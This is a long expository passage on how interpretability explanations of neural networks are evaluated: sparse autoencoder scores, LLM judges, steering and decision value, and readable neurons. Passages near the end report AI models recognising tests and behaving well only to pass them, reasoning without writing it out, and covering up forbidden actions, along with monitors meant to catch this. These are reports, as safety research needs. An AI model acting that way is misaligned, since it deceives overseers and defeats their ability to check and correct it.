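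Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and mostly studied a run with 4,096 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, which is evidence that the model uses the feature.

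### Fourteen points for a feature

The team wanted a single number to guide their work, like the error rate of an ordinary model, but wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory". They had expected a good autoencoder to describe the activity using as little total information as possible, but the amount of information didn't match their own sense of which features were readable. So they combined several rough guides, such as how accurately the autoencoder reproduced the activity, how often features were active, and whether the features made sense on inspection.

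To compare features with neurons, Bricken and colleagues had an annotator score examples on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. A high score required a confident, specific hypothesis about what the feature responds to, and it had to fit both the activations and the tokens that the feature makes more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, because the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about the median neuron. The researchers said that, "very subjectively", anything above 8 was quite interpretable.

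A gap that large is hard to explain by chance or by small choices in the rubric. But a score of 0 means only that one reader found no pattern in one set of examples. The team that built the features also ran the comparison, and it used a very small model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noted that there were still few direct comparisons of neurons and such features using human participants.

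Bricken and colleagues also used Anthropic's model Claude in place of the annotator. Claude predicted feature activity much better than neuron activity. In a separate test, Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether it makes a given token more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Under the rubric, a feature was thus interpretable only if someone could make sense of both what activates it and what it does to the output. The automated scores that became standard mostly left out the effect on the output.

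### Detection in place of prediction

Predicting a number for every token is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a straightforward simulation of 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens would cost between $12,500 and $25,000. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) warned that larger models could need hundreds of millions or even billions of descriptions, and developed cheaper tests.

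In detection scoring, a language model reads a description of a feature and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, certain tokens in each text are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Both methods use yes-or-no answers in place of predicted numbers.

These tests can also be better at catching descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI argues that simulation favours the broad one, since a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

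Suppose the test has ten texts that activate this feature, six with "don't stop" and four with "won't stop", and ten that don't, five of which use "stop" in some other way. The broad description gets all of the first ten right and five of the others, or 75 percent. The narrow one gets 80 percent. But if none of the other ten texts contained "stop", the broad description would score 100 percent. As with the red coat problem, detection catches an overly broad description only if the test includes texts that resemble those that activate the feature.

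SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for sparse autoencoders by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, uses detection scoring as one of its eight measures. The others include how well the features separate concepts and whether researchers can use them to make a model forget something. Reporting the measures side by side at least lets readers see when an autoencoder's features are readable but score poorly on the other measures.

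### False positives, false negatives and causes

In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in BERT, an earlier language model. They found that a neuron could seem to respond to one clear theme in one collection of texts and to a different theme in another. Researchers who write and test a description using the same collection won't discover this. OpenAI conceded that even its high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

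In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences, to see whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

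These neurons had the best descriptions in the whole network, but they responded to only 64 percent of the cases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only 50 percent of the cases that activated the neurons. One neuron, described as "color-related words", responded in a sentence about a violet and pink sky and in one about someone opening a bakery, but not to "magenta". The descriptions still carried some information, since they did far better than descriptions paired with neurons at random.

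Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, which may be too strict. The threshold matters a great deal for the Arabic feature, because Arabic script made up 98 percent of the tokens that activated it strongly but only 25 percent of those that barely activated it. If weak activations have little effect on the output, a description of the strong ones may be good enough. But someone who wants to monitor a network for a rare concept needs to know how often a description leads to false alarms.

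The original test used ten excerpts for each neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues show why this can miss serious errors. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but the score will reveal this only if "2001" turns up in the test. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

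$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is about half a percent. The description will almost always get a perfect score.

They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons encode the year, then replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers designed similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the output about as often as neurons chosen at random, though somewhat more often for numbers. Neurons chosen by comparing their activity directly with the relevant words had much larger effects. So the network contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

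OpenAI had said that its method describes only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effects. The causal results are therefore a reason not to use the descriptions for tasks such as editing a model, but they don't show that the score fails to measure what it was designed to measure. The false positives are stronger evidence of that failure, because the descriptions are meant to identify what activates a neuron.

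### Trained and random networks

Adebayo and colleagues had checked saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did the same for sparse autoencoders. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The researchers used a family of them called Pythia, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions:

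| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Fully randomised | Every weight, with the same average and spread as in the trained model |
| Partly randomised | Every weight except those that convert tokens to numbers and back |
| Untrained | Every weight, as it was before training began |
| Control | The numbers that stand for a token, which change each time the token occurs |

They trained autoencoders on several layers of each version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. They had a language model describe the features, then scored the descriptions by fuzzing. The score was the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

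In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Detection scores were also similar for trained and randomised models, as were standard measures of how accurately an autoencoder reproduces a layer's activity. The gap was larger in the smallest model, where the randomised versions scored lower. This fits what Bricken and colleagues found when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model: far fewer features made sense.

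A random network still turns a token into the same pattern of activity every time, at least at the start. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and a language model can correctly describe it as "the word 'span'". The control removed this link by giving each token different numbers every time, and its scores collapsed. Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from language itself, since most words and topics are rare, and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it. They tested this only in simplified models and leave open which effect matters more.

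One measure did separate trained networks from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $t$ in the examples that activate it most. (The choice of base 2 only sets the units.) A feature that responds to a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens scores 2. In trained networks the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the randomised networks it stayed low. However, the control had a high spread throughout, because its features responded to nothing in particular. Spread is therefore only informative for features that also have accurate descriptions.

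Defenders of the scores can reasonably reply that the descriptions of the random networks may be correct. If a feature responds to the word "span", then "the word 'span'" deserves a full score, whether or not the network learned anything. This differs from the result of Adebayo and colleagues, whose worst saliency maps stayed the same when the network changed and so could not have been describing it. Here the features and descriptions can be completely different in the two networks while the average score stays the same.

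Heap and colleagues largely accept this. They claim that a high average score isn't evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found something the network learned, not that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. They tested a single family of models and mostly used one language model to both write and judge the descriptions. Supporters of sparse autoencoders can add that features in trained models have consistent effects on the output, which fuzzing and detection don't measure.

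The reply defends the score by narrowing its meaning to how well a short description matches when a feature is active. A trivial feature can score well on this measure, so a random network is a poor zero point for the scale. Researchers who want to know whether they have understood what a network learned also need to compare its score with that of a random network and check what the features do. This is a small case of a measurement changing a concept, because "easy to describe" and "informative about what the network learned" had seemed to go together until someone scored a random network.

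### Asking a language model for its opinion

Researchers can compare a simulator's predictions with real activations, or they can simply ask a language model how good an explanation is. In *XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated explanations of models that make predictions from tables of data. The explanations came from five methods, including LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would have changed the output.

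Playing the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user, GPT-5.4 rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how much it would help someone act. This produced more than 138,000 ratings, which would have required a very large panel of people.

To check the marks, the researchers had 48 people rate explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. They averaged the ratings for four text explanations on each of the eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and machine ratings. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.693.

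This figure mixes two kinds of agreement. GPT-5.4 gave much higher marks for clarity, 5.7 on average, than for helping someone act, 2.9. If people also find most explanations clear but not very helpful, the correlation will be high even if people and GPT-5.4 disagree about which explanation is best. In this invented example, they disagree completely:

| Explanation and quality | People | Language model |
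|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, clarity | 6 | 5 |
| Explanation B, clarity | 5 | 6 |
| Explanation A, transparency | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation B, transparency | 2 | 3 |

People prefer A on both qualities and the language model prefers B on both, yet the rank correlation over the four rows is 0.6. Anyone choosing between explanation methods therefore needs to compare them on each quality separately. GPT-5.4 ranked the four explanations in nearly the reverse of people's order on helping someone act, with a correlation of −0.894, but the correlation on faithfulness was 0.8. Neither figure is reliable with only four explanations, and Fleischhauer and colleagues call these results exploratory.

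The comparison also doesn't test the four roles, because the researchers averaged the marks across them. GPT-5.4 gave the lowest marks for simplicity and clarity when it played an end user, which is plausible, but it may only have been following a stereotype.

The faithfulness marks are the hardest to defend. GPT-5.4 saw the explanation, the prediction, some of the input, and the names of the explanation method and the type of model, but not the model's workings. The choice of method accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in these marks, with SHAP at the top and LIME at the bottom. GPT-5.4 may have been repeating what people have written about each method. It also gave higher faithfulness marks when a plot accompanied the text, although adding a plot doesn't make an explanation truer to the model.

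For SHAP and LIME, the researchers compared these marks with a deletion-based measure of faithfulness like those from 2018 onwards, and found almost no correlation (−0.127). The marks did correlate at 0.66 to 0.75 with stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. But SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME, and that difference alone could produce much of the correlation. The marks therefore have no independent support, although deletion scores are themselves unreliable, so the lack of agreement doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 was wrong.

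Neither GPT-5.4 nor the human raters could see inside the models, so when they agree about faithfulness, they are agreeing about plausibility. Human ratings of other qualities are not much more reliable as a standard, since Hase and Bansal found that ratings didn't predict how much an explanation helped.

If human ratings are doubtful, it matters how much a correlation with them can show. Let $h$ be the correlation between people's ratings and how well people actually understand the model. If a language model's ratings correlate with people's ratings at 0.693, their own correlation with understanding must lie between

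$$0.693\,h - 0.721\sqrt{1 - h^2} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.693\,h + 0.721\sqrt{1 - h^2}.$$

If $h$ is 0.3, this range runs from about −0.48 to 0.90. The lower end is above zero only when $h$ is more than 0.72, which is far higher than the experiments with people give reason to expect. The language model could still be a good judge, perhaps a better one than the people, but we can't establish that from its agreement with them.

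The agreement can show that a language model might replace a questionnaire. That is useful to someone who wants to know which explanations people will like, and Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend their method for screening explanations before studies with people, not for replacing those studies. In the refused-loan example, a language model that agreed perfectly with the bank's customers would rank the false paragraph first. The bank would learn more by giving the language model each reply and having it predict the loan model's decisions on new applications, as Hong and Roth did with their explanations, because the bank could then check the predictions against the loan model's actual decisions.

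## Judging explanations by their use, 2023 to 2026

From 2023, a number of researchers proposed judging explanations by what they let someone predict, decide or fix. Predictions and decisions are easier to check than a language model's rating of an explanation's clarity, because nobody can easily tell whether a 5 out of 7 should have been a 4. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already asked for tests on real users and tasks, but in order to discover what interpretability is. Many of the newer proposals treat usefulness as the goal and leave interpretability undefined.

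### Predicting a model from its own account

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict how the models will answer related questions. They call this counterfactual simulatability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 says that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation is factually correct, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, when GPT-4 says the opposite.

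To measure this, the researchers had language models write new questions related to each explanation, ten for each yes-or-no answer. Annotators read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decided what answer, if any, these implied for each new question. They could use common sense to fill gaps in the explanation. The researchers dropped the questions that had no implied answer, put the rest to the model, and calculated

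$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right],$$

where $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects, and $o(x')$ is the model's actual answer. A second score, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions. It is higher for an explanation that applies to more varied cases.

In this example, adapted from one of theirs, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly:

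| New question | Implied answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can robins fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | No |
| Can bats fly? | None | Not counted |

The precision is 2 out of 4, or 0.5. If similarity is the share of content words that two questions have in common, any two of the first four questions share one content word out of three, "fly", so their similarity is 0.33 and the generality is 0.67.

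Precision averaged about 80 percent on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score 50 percent. Chen and colleagues had expected explanations written before the answer to be more precise than those written after it, but found no clear difference. When they forced a model to argue for the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent, so the test can at least detect very bad explanations.

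People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility barely correlated with its precision (0.012). The raters agreed with one another much more (0.388), so noisy ratings can't account for the result. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the models more predictable.

Precision measures how useful an explanation is to a reader, and it can penalise a faithful explanation. If a model's stated rule is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but it lacks the information that pigs are omnivores, it may answer that pigs can't use chopsticks. A reader who applies the rule will predict the opposite answer, even though the model followed it.

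A more serious problem is that Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people predict without the explanation. In the bird example, someone who had seen no explanation and expected the model to know about birds would have got all four questions right. The explanation would have halved their accuracy, which can't be seen from a precision of 0.5. Two later studies add this comparison. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict a model's answers with and without its explanation. Hong and Roth keep the background text, change only the question, and show the predictor the original question and answer both times, so the explanation is the only new information the second time.

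Chen and colleagues suggest training models on a version of the score that uses language models as readers. Developers who do this would also have to check that the answers are correct, because a model could raise its precision by giving false answers that match its explanations, such as that penguins can fly.

### The value of an explanation in a decision

People usually want to predict a model because they have a decision to make. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it could improve that decision. Their framework needs an unknown state of the world $s$, a set of possible actions $a$, and a payoff $u(a,s)$ for each combination. The best average payoff that anyone can get from information $V$ is

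$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s) \mid V = v\right]\right],$$

which means choosing the best action for each possible observation $v$ and averaging the results. The value of the information is $R_V - R_\varnothing$, where $R_\varnothing$ is the best average payoff for someone who knows only how common each state is.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing no biopsy has a fixed value in between, here 0.5. These figures for 100 patients are invented:

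| Scan | Patients | Patients with the disease | Average payoff of a biopsy | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shadow | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | Biopsy |
| Small shadow | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | Biopsy |
| No shadow | 50 | 4 | 0.08 | No biopsy |

If a doctor knows only that 40 percent of patients have the disease, the best choice is to biopsy nobody, which gives an average payoff of 0.50. Reading every scan perfectly and biopsying the 50 patients with shadows raises the average to 0.61, so the scans are worth 0.11.

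Now suppose the doctor also gets a model's prediction from each scan and a heat map explaining the prediction. Neither would help a doctor who reads scans perfectly. Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any explanation computed only from the input and the prediction, because a perfectly rational person who has the input can already infer everything about the disease that can be learned from it. Such explanations can therefore help only people who use their information imperfectly, as every real doctor does.

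Researchers then need to know what a particular reader is missing. A doctor who notices only large shadows has an average payoff of 0.58, which is 0.03 below the best possible result. A heat map that marks only large shadows would add 0.08 to the average payoff of someone with no other information, but nothing to this doctor's. A map that marks every shadow could add up to 0.03 to the doctor's. Guo and colleagues call this potential gain the human-complementary value. Their behavioural value is the gain people actually achieve, which can be negative. If the second map leads the doctor to biopsy everyone with a small shadow, but stray marks also prompt biopsies for ten patients with no shadow, the average payoff falls by 0.012.

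The distinction helps explain the results of two older experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. In one, people were poor at judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive, so an explanation could add a lot, and heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments didn't already reflect, and none changed accuracy by more than about 2 points. The researchers could have found this out beforehand with a pilot study without explanations. The problem may be common, since Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of decisions made with AI, in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

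They also tried the framework on sparse autoencoders. A language model, standing in for a human auditor, had to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The three most important features contained nearly all the information it needed, but they raised its accuracy by only 2 points, and five features raised it by 4. Much of the problem was that the auditing model failed to use the features, but a simple before-and-after test would have made the features themselves look almost useless.

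### Readable features and useful ones

Many researchers hope that features with clear meanings will also be good for steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its internal activity. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) tested this on 90 sparse autoencoders, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity.

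They measured interpretability with SAEBench's detection score. To steer a model, they added the feature's pattern $\mathbf{v}$ to the activity $\mathbf{x}$ of one layer:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\, m\, \mathbf{v},$$

where $m$ is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. With a feature for cake, the model should start writing about cake. Another language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

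$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

A text that refers to cake throughout but is only partly fluent and only partly follows the instruction gets ratings of 2, 1 and 1, for a score of 1.2. The score is 0 if any rating is 0. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used ten instructions, five to choose the strength of the push and five to measure the result.

Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This correlation is an average over all pairs of autoencoders, counting +1 when the more interpretable one also steers better and −1 when it steers worse. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated. Some of this modest correlation may come from the test itself, since a feature with a wrong description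 is unlikely to make a model write about what the description names.

The link was strongest, at 0.54, among the autoencoders with the fewest features active at once, and slightly negative among those with the most. Each group had only 15 autoencoders, and only the 0.54 figure was clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the features that steer best by amplifying one feature at a time and choosing those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53 percent over the best earlier method of choosing features, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. The drop is harder to interpret than the first result, because this time they compared interpretability with the improvement in steering, and an autoencoder that already steers well has less room to improve.

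The interpretability score is a weak guide to which autoencoder will steer well, so it makes more sense to measure steering directly. The score could still be a good measure of readability, since it tests whether a description matches the texts that activate a feature, whereas steering depends on what the feature does to the output. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, a correlation of about 0.3 suggests that the ability to read a network is separate from the ability to control it, so a claim that one autoencoder is "more interpretable" should specify which ability it refers to.

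### Actions and predictions

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar standard for the whole field. It argues that interpretability research lacks good criteria for success more than it lacks methods. It calls research actionable if what the research reveals about a model leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. Finding mislabelled training examples and removing them to improve accuracy would count.

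Orgad and colleagues grade research on how concrete the proposed action is and how well someone has tested it. A remark that the findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. In the refused-loan example, the short reply suggests a concrete action, reducing the applicant's debts, but the bank would still have to check that applicants who do so are then accepted. They also want researchers to say who should act and to compare their method with ordinary alternatives. The comparison matters because, as they point out, prompting or further training often steers language models better than interpretability methods do. They don't expect every study to have an immediate use, and they defend exploratory work that later research can build on.

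In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A test must be able to prove the claim wrong. The claim must also hold in repeated runs and on new kinds of input, and it should help people anticipate which inputs will cause problems.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Someone examining the model for bias finds a neuron that controls the choice of gender. But in the examples used to study the neuron, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so it could represent either the profession or the gender. If it represents the profession, the model may be biased, but if it represents a gender stated in the text, using it isn't bias. A few sentences about female doctors and male nurses could show which it represents,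 while thousands more examples of the same kind wouldn't.

Lee, Liu and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature linked to refusing requests, and found that it did not generalize to ordinary web text. A failed prediction like this shows where an explanation stops working, which an average score may not reveal.

### Laboratories change their priorities

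Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now tries to solve particular safety problems directly and uses experiments to measure its progress.

One of Nanda and colleagues' examples comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, where the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. They explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent.

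*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later tool from Anthropic that puts a model's internal activity into words. The researchers trained one language model to describe an activation and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful descriptions, so the researchers needed other evidence of the descriptions' quality. Part of that evidence came from a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. The tool also helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its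 output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, announced a broader change in the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

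Lindsey also gives reasons that have more to do with the models than with the research. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were thinking at the time.

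This change is a decision about priorities by a company with urgent problems to solve. It doesn't show that complete explanation is impossible or was the wrong definition of interpretability. It does affect which measures matter to the team, because a monitor for hidden misbehaviour can be scored on how much it catches and how often it raises false alarms.

### What usefulness can miss

A tool can be useful without anyone understanding the model better. Wang and colleagues' selection method improves steering by finding features with large effects, whether or not anyone can say what those features mean. Supporters can reply that they wanted control, much as Krishnan argued that people value interpretability for the sake of other goals. That is a good reason to use the tool, but not to treat its steering score as a measure of understanding. A successful prediction that could easily have failed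 is better evidence of understanding. The Sonnet 4.5 case partly qualifies, because if the model was behaving well only because it recognised the tests, suppressing that recognition should have made its behaviour worse, and it did. Researchers can strengthen this kind of evidence by also subtracting unrelated patterns of the same size, to rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect.

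Explanations can also improve decisions without informing anyone. In the hotel-review experiment, heat maps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for the real ones, and the margins of error overlap. The random heat maps revealed nothing about why the model reached its answer, but they may have made people more willing to follow its advice, which would do harm wherever the advice was wrong. Researchers can control for this by using random highlighting as a placebo, as in medical trials. Subtracting the placebo's effect would leave about 3 of the real heat maps' 10 points. It would also help to test people separately on cases where the model is wrong.

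*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about research on model internals. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which brain scans, analyzed with the standard statistics of the time, appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. Interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, so Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

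The objection that usefulness may not carry over from one task to another is harder to answer. Even changing the payoffs can reverse which of two explanations is worth more. In the biopsy example, a heat map that marks all shadows alike is worth 0.11 on its own, and one that marks only large shadows is worth 0.08. If avoiding an unnecessary biopsy matters more, so that doing nothing is worth 0.7, the first map is worth 0.01 and the second 0.04. Guo and colleagues can handle this by calculating the value over a range of payoffs and reporting the worst case. But their calculation still concerns a single unknown, whether the patient has the disease, so it can't show whether either map would help an auditor find out if the model works less well for women. For that, researchers have to test several tasks, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed with their matrix, or check whether an explanation's predictions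 hold on new kinds of input.

A decision-theoretic score also requires someone to list the possible states and payoffs in advance, which is impossible for problems nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to keep trying to understand models more generally, and Anthropic's team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise. An audit like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, in which the investigator has to discover what is wrong with a model, probably comes closest to testing usefulness for unforeseen problems. But someone planted the fault in that audit, and faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

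## The dispute over readable neurons, October and November 2026

In October 2026, less than two months before Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from complete explanations, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that the prospects for understanding networks neuron by neuron were far better than he had feared. A pole is one side of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, and he estimated that roughly 90 percent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

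Cammarata had also started the 2023 project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. He writes that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by that project's most generous measure. The figure depended on the measure even then, since only about 0.3 percent of neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

The later figure for the share of readable neurons is about fifty times the one from three years earlier, but the two come from different models and tools. The people who produced them also treated weak activations differently and had different ideas of what counts as "one thing".

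### Cammarata's case and his caution

Superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, implies that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because it has too few neurons. Cammarata thinks most of the odd combinations arise through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends from there. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

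The best-known polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an early image network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now believes that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the improved version.

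Cammarata treats the 90 percent as a rough number from preliminary audits, and writes that it varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what people "view as 'one thing'". He doubts that a single score matters much and warns against optimising it. He kept one only because early readers of the essay felt lost without it. In the samples he has examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Those samples were small, and not being an arbitrary mixture is a weaker condition than having "one main job".

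### What changed between the two figures

Qwen3-32B is about twenty times as large as GPT-2 XL, and its design is about six years newer. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI's scores fell when its team tried larger models, but design can matter a great deal. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that lets only its strongest neurons stay active and predicts text about equally well. A language model described 100 neurons and then used each description to pick out the texts that activate the neuron. It was right 86.6 percent of the time for the sparse model, where guessing would score 50 percent. That score is 43 percent higher than the ordinary model's, which works out to about 61 percent. Both models were tested the same way, so most of the difference must have come from the networks.

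The tools for describing neurons also improved. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote each description from a few excerpts, but researchers can now have AI agents run repeated experiments on a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

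Weak activations are harder to deal with. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a layer while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. They measured how distinguishable the texts that activate each unit are. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder units when only the most strongly activating texts were used, but noticeably worse when texts were sampled from the whole range of activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* offers a possible reason. Even neurons closely tied to one concept also respond to others, and each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths. A high threshold can therefore exclude the other concepts and make a neuron look as if it has one meaning.

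Cammarata says that the Titanic neuron's weak activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. With invented figures, its positive side might look like this:

| Texts | Share of activations | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 5% | 8 to 10 |
| Other sea voyages | 25% | 3 to 4 |
| Steam engines | 20% | 1 to 2 |
| No clear pattern | 50% | below 1 |

Activations above half of the maximum show a single function. The strongest 10 percent of activations are split equally between the Titanic and other voyages, so the person interpreting them has to decide whether the two count as one function. A random sample of all activations shows no clear pattern half of the time.

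Even so, the choice of threshold may explain less of the rise from 1.7 percent than one might expect, because OpenAI's usual test already took half of its excerpts from a neuron's strongest activations.

The 2023 and 2026 figures also used different counting rules. The 2023 figure was the share of neurons that passed a test, while the 2026 figure is an estimate of how many poles have one main job, "often with small related offshoots". A neuron with a clear job and some offshoots might get a poor score from a simulator but still count as readable under the 2026 rule. A similar gap had already appeared for GPT-2 XL, when human raters in Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues' study liked descriptions that scored poorly on average.

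A neuron can also score high and still respond to more than one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific parts, describes a neuron from a small Gemma model that scored 0.93 on an automated test but responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a difference. Neurons in most recent language models are gated, which means that each one multiplies two quantities:

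$$a = \sigma(g)\,u,$$

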